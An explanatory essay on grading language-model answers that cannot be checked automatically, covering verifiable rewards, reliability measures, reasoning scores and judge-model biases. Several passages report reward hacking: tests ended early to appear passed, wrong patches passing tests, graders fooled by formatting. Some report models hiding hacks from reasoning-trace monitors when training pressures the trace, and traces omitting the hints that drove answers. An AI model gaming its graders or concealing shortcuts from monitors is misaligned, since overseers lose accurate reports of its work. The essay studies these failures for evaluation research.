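# Grading open-ended reasoning by language models when no answer can be checked

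## How model answers are graded, and which ones cannot be checked

Grading a language model means scoring the text it writes in reply to a prompt. Some answers are easy to grade because a program can check them. It can compare the model's answer to a sum with the correct number, or run software the model wrote to see whether it works. Other prompts ask for a plan to cut a city's traffic, a design for a research project or an argument about whether eating meat is wrong. These have no answer key, so the score has to come from a person or from a judge model, a second language model that grades the first one's output.

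A task is verifiable if a program, proof checker or agreed answer key can confirm its answer, and non-verifiable if no practical check of that kind exists. People now use language models for a lot of non-verifiable work, and the methods for grading it are much less settled than those for grading arithmetic.

### One grade, two uses

Developers use grades to compare and train models. To compare models, they run each one on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of prompts with a way of scoring the answers, and look at the total scores. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained attempts a prompt many times, and a grader gives each attempt a score, called the "reward". An algorithm then adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

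Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people at AI labs and at start-ups that build training tasks, describe a task as a prompt plus a grader, which a lab can use for either benchmarking or training. One start-up employee told them that requests for training outnumber requests for benchmarking by perhaps ten or twenty to one. A faulty grader makes benchmark results misleading, but in training it causes the model to learn the grader's errors.

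Mathematics and code came first because programs can grade them automatically and with little computation. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes how to train a family of open models, named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Earlier practice relied on a reward model, a network that learns from human preferences to predict which answers people would like. *Tulu 3* replaced this with a simple function that returned 10 if it could confirm the answer and 0 otherwise. About half of the roughly 30,000 prompts were maths problems with known answers. The rest contained instructions that a program can test, such as "use this word at least three times". On a test of school arithmetic, the smaller of the two reported models rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the larger stayed at 93.5%. A year later, in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) called RLVR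 the major new stage of training to emerge that year.

The arithmetic behind a common version of the method, GRPO, is simple enough to do by hand. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer gets a value

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

which sets how strongly the algorithm reinforces or discourages it. Say the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are right, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2% or 3% of the time.

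Checkers make mistakes even in maths and code, where answers can be checked. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such mistakes. In one audit, researchers rewrote correct maths answers in equivalent forms, as one might write 0.5 for 1/2, and four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. In code, checkers tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong answers. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the unit tests (small programs that check a piece of code) while only some of them reflect good engineering decisions. An answer is "verifiable" when one of its properties can be checked, such as whether it passes these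 tests, and that may not be the property people care about most.

### Verifier's law

How much does easy checking matter? The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, starts from the fact that a sudoku takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check. He goes on to propose a "verifier's law", that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. By verifiable he means that a task has five properties:

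1. Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: one can check many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem from better to worse.

For a competition maths problem with an answer key, people agree on the correct answer, and graders can check many responses quickly and with little noise. Each answer is only right or wrong, though Wei points out that averaging over many examples gives a graded score. A memo on traffic policy does badly on nearly all of these criteria. Readers disagree about what a good memo is, a careful reading takes an hour, and a hurried one adds noise. Writing an answer key or a good set of tests in advance can reduce some of these problems by making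 later checks quicker and easier.

Karpathy's essay *Verifiability* makes much the same claim. He writes that a model can practise a task only if the setting is resettable (a new attempt can start), efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable (some automatic process scores each one). Models have to learn anything else by generalizing from other training or by weaker means such as imitation. Both writers expect uneven progress, with models improving quickly in maths and code and lagging in creative and strategic work.

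Despite the word "law", these are hypotheses about what training can achieve, and the evidence for them is weaker than it looks. Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that models have so far solved them. But he also observes that a benchmark lacking the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If so, the record would contain mostly solved, easily checked benchmarks even if models were improving just as fast at tasks that are hard to check.

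Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the prompts and the kind of reward. One copy practised maths problems with an exact checker. Another practised open-ended chat, scored by a reward model that had no reference answers.

| Training | Maths test (MATH500) | Hard competition maths (AIME) | Open-ended chat (AlpacaEval 2) |
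|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| Maths prompts, exact checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 |

The copy trained without an exact check did almost as well at maths, except on the hardest problems, and far better at conversation. This is a problem for the strong reading of verifier's law, that an exact check is what makes training work. But the models were small, and most of the maths gain was in place after only 1,000 prompts, so the training may have drawn out ability that the base model already had. The chat scores also came from a judge model, and without an answer key it is hard to tell whether 61.2 reflects better conversation or just conversation that judge models like.

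The same difficulty applies to the broader case in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026). Todd treats verifiability as a matter of degree, arguing that the usual techniques still work on tasks that are harder to verify but take longer. He cites a benchmark of realistic legal work on which a leading model completed nothing in March 2026 and a successor completed about 16% by November. He grants that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. His evidence makes it hard to argue that models aren't improving outside maths and code. But it consists largely of grades, so for the least checkable tasks it is only as reliable as those grades. None of this contradicts the modest version of verifier's law, that easy checking makes training quicker and cheaper.

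### Why a task resists checking

Two tasks can be equally hard to check for unrelated reasons. *Benchmarking Real Work* calls a task "fuzzy" if it is hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because the goal is clear but success is hard to confirm. Splitting these two categories further is useful because the remedies differ.

Some answers are hard to check only because checking takes a lot of labour and money. Wei's example is an essay full of factual claims, which can take longer to fact-check than to write. Each claim is true or false, and someone with enough time and a library could find out which. If checking gets faster and cheaper, the task may become an ordinary verifiable one.

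Other answers can be checked only after a long delay. Wei notes that anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years. Paying the grader more would not shorten the wait much, and training a model requires thousands of scores right away.

Then there are underspecified questions. "Where should we take my parents for dinner?" has no right answer until someone adds the town, the budget and the fact that one parent is allergic to shellfish. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives this idea a mathematical form. Let H(Y) be the uncertainty about the right output before anyone has seen the prompt, and I(X;Y) the part of it that the prompt X removes. The ratio R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y) is then a ceiling on how reliable any model can be, and the shortfall has two parts:

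1 − R* = δ_r + δ_u

The first part, δ_r, disappears once someone supplies the missing context. The second, δ_u, always remains because it depends on matters such as taste that have no fixed value. Suppose eight restaurants are equally likely to be the right one (three bits of uncertainty) and the prompt narrows them to two (one bit). R* is then 2/3. If knowing about the allergy would settle the choice, the missing third is all δ_r and the task is verifiable in principle. Majumdar puts medical diagnosis and factual questions in this group and creative writing among the tasks with a permanent gap. The scheme leaves out cost and delay, which can make a definite answer impractical to look up.

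Sometimes experts disagree even though the question is clear. Two experienced piano teachers can hear the same recital and rank the pupils differently, each understanding the other's reasons, and no later event will show who was right. Averaging the rankings of a large panel of teachers might still give a stable result, which would be a usable standard for how well the pupils play in the profession's opinion.

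Last, there are questions that no accepted method can settle, such as whether it was wrong to break a promise to a dying relative to spare the rest of the family. Averaging a panel's judgments would show what the panel believes, but few people would take that as the answer. Many conceptual questions in philosophy are like this, although people can still make progress by arguing about them.

Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems act as people intend, also worry that running the test may itself be dangerous. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* calls this case "unsafe to verify".

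A real task usually mixes several of these. The traffic memo contains facts that someone could look up with some effort, forecasts that can be checked in five years, a goal the client never stated, and a trade-off between drivers and residents that no study will resolve. Only parts of the memo can therefore be checked. In *LLM verification*, Cunningham (2025) predicts that documents will carry checklists of properties that language models have verified, such as accurate citations in a legal memo. Such a checklist would cover the facts in the traffic memo but would help little with the trade-off.

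A task can also look non-verifiable because every attempt at it is hopeless. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a trial in which 12 models, released over about three years, each tried to reproduce a published AI experiment. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed when graded as a success or a failure, but attempts had been improving since GPT-3.5 when graded against a list of 14 requirements. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that a check could hardly have distinguished between them, as with the all-wrong group in the earlier GRPO arithmetic. In 2023 an observer might reasonably have concluded that the task was non-verifiable by nature. This is one example from a coding-heavy project, and it does not show that answers to ethical questions will also become checkable as attempts improve.

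### Reliability, validity and robustness

A grade that rests on judgement can be assessed for reliability, validity and robustness. Reliability is the extent to which repeated grades, or grades by different graders, agree. If a lecturer graded policy memos by word count, her grades would be perfectly reliable, because anyone who recounted the words would get the same number. Validity is the extent to which a grade measures the quality it stands for. Word count might have a little validity at first, if the students who thought hardest also wrote the most. If the students then learned how she graded and wrote memos that were twice as long but no better, the grades would lose that validity while staying just as reliable. Robustness is the extent to which a grade stays valid despite irrelevant changes to the answer or a sustained effort to raise the grade, and word count lacks it. When a model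 in training raises its score without improving the quality the score stands for, researchers call it reward hacking.

All three problems also occur in maths and code. A checker that looks only at the final number gives full marks to a right answer reached through flawed steps. Gupta and Joshi point out that this grade is valid for the answer, and is an error only if the designer meant to reward sound reasoning.

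Their survey also suggests that poor reliability does less damage in training than poor robustness. If a checker accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of right ones, and these errors fall at random, the training signal is multiplied by J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. As long as J stays above zero, the model should still learn, but more slowly. In one experiment, the researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which makes J 0.2. The model still climbed from 4.8% to 72.0% on a maths test, against 75.9% with clean rewards, though a different model collapsed with 30% of rewards reversed. Errors that a model can learn to trigger can do more damage. In a second experiment, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with a clean checker.

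### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually begin with reliability, because it is the easiest of the three to measure: give the same answers to two graders and compare. The plainest statistic is percentage agreement, the share of answers on which they reach the same verdict. It can mislead badly. Suppose two graders each mark 100 answers as pass or fail, with these results:

| | Second grader: pass | Second grader: fail | Total |
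|---|---|---|---|
| First grader: pass | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| First grader: fail | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 84 answers out of 100, which sounds respectable. But both of them pass nearly everything, so they would agree most of the time even if they handed out their verdicts by lottery. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

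Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.84, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given each grader's overall pass rate. Both pass an answer by chance with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and both fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so p_e is 0.82. Kappa is therefore 0.02/0.18, or about 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the table, the second grader failed only two of the ten answers that the first failed, so they hardly agreed on which answers were bad.

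If the second grader instead passed all 100 answers without reading them, agreement with the first grader would rise to 90%, but kappa would fall to zero.

Kappa depends on the mix of answers as well as on the graders. If each grader had passed half the answers and they had still agreed on 84, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.68. Kappas from two sets of answers with very different pass rates are therefore hard to compare. Values between 0.61 and 0.80 are commonly called "substantial", but the cut-offs are arbitrary.

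For scores on a scale, researchers often report a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. A constant difference in severity between graders does not affect it. If one grader gives three memos 5, 6 and 8 out of ten and another gives them 2, 3 and 5, the correlation is 1 although they agree on no score. Both graders rank the memos in the same order, but with a pass mark of 5, the first passes all three and the second passes only one.

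Graders who make the same mistakes can also produce high figures on any of these measures. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the errors of nine leading judge models overlapped so much that the nine models were equivalent to about two independent votes.

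## Why common scores fail to reward thorough reasoning

Two graders can agree on every memo while both are marking the wrong quality. People who ask a language model an open-ended question usually hope for thorough reasoning, and we have to define that before we can ask whether a score rewards it.

When a question has more than one reading, a thorough reasoner notices this and says which one she is answering. She states the assumptions her answer rests on. She looks for the considerations that would change her conclusion if the facts about them were different, and weighs them against each other. Her confidence matches the strength of her evidence.

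Thorough reasoning does not require a long answer. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that a long chain of text does not amount to solving a problem unless some mechanism constrains, evaluates and revises the steps along the way. Thoroughness also differs from hedging. A weather forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day never sounds overconfident, but her forecasts don't help anyone plan. Nor is thoroughness the same as coverage, the number of relevant considerations an answer mentions. A doctor who names twelve possible causes of chest pain has covered more than one who names two and orders the test that tells them apart, but most patients would prefer the second doctor's approach.

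### Three answers about a bus lane

Suppose a city asks a language model, "Did the new bus lane reduce traffic?" The lane opened in June on a road where an automatic counter recorded an average of 20,000 vehicles a day in April and 17,000 in July, a fall of 15%. The city also supplies the previous year's figures, which were 20,500 in April and 17,600 in July. Schools close in July. There are no counts for the autumn and no measurements of speed or delay.

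In Answer A, the model writes one sentence: yes, the bus lane cut traffic by 15%.

In Answer B, the model states that it takes "traffic" to mean the number of vehicles, because the counter cannot show whether the queues got shorter. It then considers whether the school holidays could explain the fall. The number of vehicles also fell by 14% between the same two months of the previous year, when there was no bus lane. The same percentage fall this year would have left about 17,170 vehicles a day in July, only 170 more than the counter recorded. The model concludes that the lane probably made little difference to the number of vehicles. It adds that one earlier year is not enough to rule out a modest effect, and that a count in October, with the schools open, would help settle this.

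Answer C is a page long, with separate headings for the weather, fuel prices, school holidays, working from home, cycling, diversion onto side streets and public attitudes. The weather and school holidays get one sentence each. The answer also includes a made-up figure, that bus lanes cut traffic by 23% on average in European cities. Its conclusion is that the lane has likely contributed to the reduction, although many factors are involved.

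Suppose the person who wrote the answer key looked only at this year's counts and put down "yes". Answer A is marked right, Answer C leans far enough towards "yes" to pass, and Answer B is marked wrong. Changing the key to "no" would mark Answer B right, but a model that wrote only "No" would also get full marks. If the key were "impossible to say", a model could get full marks by writing just that, with no reasoning.

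A quick reader, with a minute for each answer and no time to look at the data, would make different mistakes. Answer A looks careless to him. Answer B is sensible but seems narrow, since it discusses only one alternative explanation. Answer C has headings, a statistic and some words of caution, so it looks like the work of someone who has thought of everything. Say he gives them 4, 6 and 9 out of ten. GRPO, the training method described earlier, would turn the two sets of scores into these values, positive for answers to reinforce and negative for answers to discourage:

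| | Score from the key | Value in training | Quick reader's score | Value in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A (confident guess) | 1 | +0.71 | 4 | −1.14 |
| Answer B (weighs the rival cause) | 0 | −1.41 | 6 | −0.16 |
| Answer C (long list, false figure) | 1 | +0.71 | 9 | +1.30 |

Training with either grader makes the model less likely to give Answer B, and the effect is much stronger with the key than with the reader. Yet someone who spent ten minutes studying the previous year's counts would have ranked Answer B first.

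### How a score becomes a habit

The general argument behind the example has three premises:

1. A score for the final answer ignores the reasoning that led to it.
2. Where there is no final answer to check, graders short of time go by visible signs of care, such as length, headings, statistics and caveats.
3. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the model learns to produce the signs.

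Outcome grading scores only the final answer and so ignores reasoning by design, while process grading scores the steps. The harm from outcome grading is easiest to see in how models handle uncertainty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that scoring models by accuracy rewards unwarranted guessing. Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing therefore scores better on average even when p is 0.05. An earlier version of the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Right-or-wrong grading also gives no credit for asking what an ambiguous question means, though that may be the best response. OpenAI's *Why language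 models hallucinate* points out that some real-world questions are unanswerable however capable the model is, so greater accuracy would not remove the problem.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating a confidence target, t, in each prompt. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

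which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points, and a model that is 60% sure should expect to lose 3 points by answering. Standardized exams such as the older American SAT used penalties of this kind to discourage bluffing.

There is evidence that changing the scoring rule changes what models do. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward that gives full marks for either a correct answer or an explicit statement of uncertainty. A model trained with this reward declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in a factual quiz, mostly ones it would have got wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, while its overall accuracy fell slightly. Declining every question would also have earned full marks, but a separate penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour kept the model answering. Without that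 penalty, the reward could have produced a model that only hedged. Both schemes also need some way to identify a wrong answer, and neither has a suitable score for Answer B, which gives a qualified conclusion and the reason for it.

Without an answer key, someone has to read the answer, and careful reading takes time. To see what is wrong with Answer C, a reader must notice that the 23% has no source and that the school holidays matter far more than the weather, while the headings are visible at a glance. Judge models have a similar weakness. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that they tend to favour longer answers, even ones that contain errors, and often pass fluent answers with subtle factual mistakes. WildBench, which uses a judge model to give each response to a real user a score out of ten, is the only one of the ten benchmarks to give any credit for uncertainty,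 but its grading instructions suggest a lower score for "I don't know" than for a fair answer with minor fabrications.

Checking that each step follows from the one before does not solve this. Cai and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which a model makes an early mistake and then builds on it with steps that each look reasonable. A grader who looks for smoothness will find it in such an answer. Still, the premise concerns how graders commonly work. It leaves open how well an expert with ample time or a judge model with better instructions would do.

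Whether training then produces the signs without the substance depends on how easy the signs are to fake. If the quick reader looked up every statistic, the easiest way to impress him would be to use real ones, so the sign would come with some substance. A heading, however, takes no effort to add. Models often take an easy route to a high score when one exists. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding, in which a model could score well through actions that the designers had not intended. Every model they tested did this at a non-negligible rate in most of the settings, and reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raised the rate.

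IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that such shortcuts become more frequent as models grow more capable, even alongside true improvements. A model trained on a poor score may therefore come to both reason better and decorate its answers more. The argument supports only the weaker conclusion that the score can rise without any gain in thoroughness, and that nobody can tell from the score alone how much of a rise came from decoration.

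### Does accuracy over many tasks make up for it?

One could object that models are judged on many questions, so lucky guesses average out. Suppose one model reasons well enough to get 80% of yes-or-no questions right and another guesses at random. On a single question, the guesser has an even chance of being right. Over 400 questions, it will score between 45% and 55% about 95% of the time, far below 80%. Training also averages over many attempts, so sound methods should earn more reward than lucky ones in the long run. On this view, accuracy over many tasks already measures reasoning, and nobody needs to grade the steps.

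Averaging corrects for lucky answers, but not for a method that reliably gets right answers for bad reasons, such as recalling them from the training data. If such methods are common, models with the same accuracy should differ in how well they reason.

Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, looked for such differences. They took nine small open models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and six benchmarks with known answers in mathematics, science and common sense. Each model wrote 16 reasoning traces for every problem. A judge model then scored a sample of the traces from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

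- faithfulness, meaning no contradictions or unjustified leaps
- coherence, meaning that each step follows from the last
- utility, meaning that each step helps to solve the problem
- factuality, meaning that the claims are true and grounded in the problem.

The reasoning score for a trace is the average of (s − 1)/4 over the four qualities, where s is the judge's score for that quality. A trace with four 5s gets 1, and a trace with four 2s gets 0.25.

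The "filter" in the name selects traces by confidence. For each trace, the researchers took the 10% of tokens (words or parts of words) to which the model had given the lowest probabilities, and averaged those probabilities. They kept the 10% of traces with the highest averages and reported the mean reasoning score, out of 100, for a sample of them. They reasoned that the quality of confident traces matters most because systems in use often act on whichever answer the model is most sure of.

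Four of the nine models show the main results:

| Model | Accuracy, one attempt per problem (%) | Accuracy, most confident 10% of traces (%) | Filtered Reasoning Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.5 | 64.5 | 68.1 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 68.9 | 79.3 | 69.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 68.2 | 77.1 | 88.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 42.9 | 70.2 | 79.9 |

The most accurate of the nine models, Qwen2.5-7B, ranked seventh on the new reasoning score, while the smallest DeepSeek model ranked eighth on accuracy and second on the reasoning score. On one mathematics benchmark, two models tied at 63.6% accuracy but differed by 16.5 points on the reasoning score. In 34 cases, two models were within five percentage points in accuracy on a benchmark, and in 28 of those the gap between their reasoning scores was larger than the gap in accuracy.

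That is evidence against the claim that accuracy already captures reasoning, but it isn't decisive. A measure can separate models for irrelevant reasons, so a wider gap doesn't prove the measure is valid. Some of the reversal also comes from the filter. On their most confident traces, the small DeepSeek model was right more often than Qwen2.5-7B, 70.2% against 64.5%, so accuracy and the reasoning score rank these two models in the same order when both use the same traces. Phi-4-Reasoning lost many of its marks for repeating itself after reaching a correct solution, which is a milder fault than bad logic.

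The scores come from a judge model that had access to the correct answer, which may have influenced how it rated the steps. Pathak and colleagues compared it with ten human annotators on 500 traces, and 78% of its scores were within one point of the human score. Two graders choosing numbers from 1 to 5 at random would be that close 52% of the time. The correlation of 0.73 is better evidence that the judge model and the annotators were rating the same thing. But only one person scored each trace, so the study doesn't measure how much people agree with each other. A more serious concern is that two measures of reasoning quality can disagree, even on problems with an answer key. When the researchers also scored the traces with a process reward model, a network trained to rate individual steps, its ratings hardly correlated with the judge model's across all traces (0.15), although they did among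 the confident ones (0.78).

For non-verifiable tasks, averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem, because there is no accuracy to average. A reader who prefers Answer C will keep preferring answers like it over the next thousand questions, so the average will precisely measure the wrong quality.

### The answer, the argument or the trace

If the final answer is not enough, a grader could read the argument that the model presents to the user, or the reasoning trace it wrote beforehand. An example in *Filtered Reasoning Score* shows that the choice matters. A model was asked to add 11 to the greatest common factor of 6432 and 132. It first took the factor to be 4, then broke both numbers into primes and got 12. It noticed the conflict, repeated the calculation, confirmed the result by another method and correctly answered 23. The trace scored 2 on all four qualities, while the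 same model's tidy solution to a problem about an octagon scored 5 on all four.

The first trace deserves its low marks as an explanation for a reader, since it contradicts itself and repeats itself. But it is rather good as rough working, because the model used a second method, found a mistake and corrected it. Cai and colleagues name the failure to do this as a central weakness of language models. Penalizing messy working might teach a model to stop checking, or just to stop writing the checks down.

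A trace may also fail to record what produced the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) put hints about the answer into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its trace mentioned the hint only about one time in four, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026). The Japanese edition, 科学なるほど新聞's *AIの「考え中」の文* (2026), adds that traces not mentioning the hint were on average about 1.4 times as long as the others, and that many went through the options one by one. A grader looking for signs of care would probably have preferred these longer traces.

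Traces are still useful for catching cheating. Naru News describes OpenAI research from 2025 in which a monitor that saw only a model's actions caught 60% of the cases where the model ended its tests early so that they appeared to pass. A monitor that also read the trace caught 95%. But when the researchers penalized another model's trace during training, the model still cheated, though less often, and the talk of cheating disappeared from its trace.

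Google has since reported a similar effect in the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). To estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's trace, Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model, so the figures do not describe Argon itself. Over the course of training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention in its trace rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the trace was no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the direct pressure on the trace was the cause.

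If the number of hacks rose in line with those features of the solutions, there were roughly 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The model still discussed most of its hacks openly, but a developer who counted suspicious words would have believed that it was improving while it took more shortcuts than before.

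Some models can also shape their traces more than others. Cheng reports that an older Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has more control over its trace than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark that measures such control did not yet exist. The more control a model has, the less a grader can treat its trace as a record of how it worked.

These are reasons to grade the argument shown to the reader and leave the trace unscored, so that people can keep using it to look for cheating. The drawback is that a model may reach its conclusion one way and then write a different, respectable argument for it. This hardly matters for the city with the bus lane, because the previous year's counts support Answer B whatever the model did before writing it, and anyone at the council can check them. It matters more to someone deciding whether to trust the same model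 on a question without such figures. That person has good reason to read the trace as well, provided that no reward depends on it.

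## Judge models that give an overall verdict

A reader who spent ten minutes on the bus-lane answers would have put Answer B first. A developer who needs a hundred thousand grades by tomorrow can't pay people to spend ten minutes on each, so they usually use a judge model instead. In the simplest setup, the judge model gives an overall verdict, which is one score or preference for the whole answer, without separate criteria.

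### How a judge model works

Single-answer scoring has four steps:

1. A developer writes instructions that describe the task, name the qualities that matter, such as helpfulness and accuracy, and set a scale, often 1 to 10.
2. A program adds the user's question and the answer, sometimes with a reference answer for comparison.
3. The judge model writes a short explanation and then a score in a fixed format.
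4. The program picks out the score. To grade a whole model, it averages the scores over every prompt in the benchmark.

In pairwise comparison, the judge model reads two answers to the same question, labelled A and B, and names the better one or declares a tie. Careful developers run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Some researchers use the probabilities the judge model assigns to "A" and "B" instead of its written verdict, so that 0.9 for A counts as a clearer preference than 0.6.

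A judge that scores answers one at a time might give Answers B and C an 8 each, which hides the difference between them. Comparing the two directly shows that difference but not whether either answer is good. Comparison also takes more work. For each prompt, scoring 32 models takes 32 scores, while comparing every pair of them takes 496 verdicts.

The method spread after 2023, when researchers released MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions. GPT-4, the strongest judge in the MT-Bench study, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. Earlier automatic graders mostly counted the words an answer shared with a reference text, which helps little when a question has many good answers. With a judge model, developers could grade almost any kind of writing by writing a paragraph that described what they wanted.

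That agreement figure has hardly moved since. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judge models on 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons that human experts had judged. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the best, agreed with the experts 85% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51. Ties probably explain most of the gap, because the agreement figure leaves out pairs that the experts called a tie, and kappa apparently includes them. If so, judge models are good at picking the winner when experts see one, but much worse at recognizing that two answers are equally good. Norman and colleagues instead attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they estimate at about one third because there are three possible verdicts. At that rate, however, 85% agreement would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or about 0.78.

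### Order of presentation

A judge model is biased if something unrelated to quality consistently shifts its verdicts in one direction. Researchers test for a bias by changing only that factor and checking whether the verdict changes. For example, they swap two answers to test whether their order matters. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in only about two thirds of cases.

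Position bias has shrunk the most. Norman and colleagues measured how far one position's share of wins was from one half. The difference was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 0.083 for GPT-5.4. For the small model Qwen 3 8B it was 0.192, so one position won about 69% of the time. None of the five judges in *Judging the Judges* (2026) exceeded 0.04, and *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that the bias has almost disappeared from judges released in 2026.

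In *Who Judges Matters*, however, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of older open models compare answers in both orders, and 55.4% of the verdicts reversed. Random error alone can't explain this rate, because if a judge chose a given answer with probability q whatever the order, its two verdicts would differ with probability 2q(1 − q), which is at most 50%.

Repeating the test in the same order would not reveal the problem, because a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Qwen 3 8B had the most repeatable verdicts of the judges that Norman and colleagues checked, scoring 0.992 out of 1.

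### Length

Researchers isolate the effect of length by padding an answer. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) instructs a model to add relevant but redundant sentences without changing the style. The padded answer is no better than the original, so a judge shouldn't prefer it. In the 2023 study, some judges preferred padded answers more than 90% of the time.

Recent results on length bias conflict. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict (below 0.011 for each of their 21 judges). But they used the models' original answers, where longer answers may also be better or worse, and this can hide a length bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, which counts the verdicts that flip after a rewrite, found a length bias in all five of its 2026 judges. Length bias still exists, though it may well be weaker than it was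 in 2023.

### Style and confident tone

*Judging the Judges* tested style with pairs of answers that had identical content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, the markup that produces headings, bullet points and bold type. On a scale where zero means no preference, four of the five judges favoured markdown by between 0.40 and 0.76, while GPT-4o scored only 0.10. Judges like those four would give Answer C credit for its headings. Some preference for formatting would be reasonable because it can make an answer easier to read, but the four judges' preference was much stronger than that of two people who read 30 of the pairs. The people chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while the four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs, although the human sample is tiny.

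Fluency is harder to separate from content, because rewriting a clumsy passage often changes its meaning. It can also mislead a judge. In an example from *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026), a model wrote an investor pitch for a company selling school tutoring in China. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude 4.5 Opus gave it 9.3, praising its confident projections and professional tone. Neither accounted for China's 2021 ban on this kind of business. When the judges had to write out relevant knowledge of the field before grading, Claude's score dropped to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, but Gemini still gave 9.9. The example was hand-picked, but it shows that a judge may fail to use relevant knowledge it has.

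To test the effect of tone, researchers make one answer more assertive without changing its claims. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), this shifted the probability of the verdict by 0.04 to 0.11 under an ordinary prompt. One alternative prompt cut the shift to 0.02 or less, while another, which had the judge reason through a set of quality dimensions, raised it to between 0.08 and 0.14. *JudgeProfile* (2026) found that judges' preferences were associated about as strongly with assertiveness (0.149) as with depth (0.147), but this can't show which of the two a judge is responding to. None of these studies tracks the effect of confident tone over time, but *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found that appeals to authority and emotional wording still sway judges from 2026.

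### A model's own output

Judge models often choose their own answers over those of other models. This isn't necessarily bias, since a strong model's answers may be better. Researchers therefore looked at questions the judge itself had answered wrongly and counted how often it still chose its own answer. This test is misleading, because a model that got a question wrong is probably also bad at judging answers to it, whoever wrote them.

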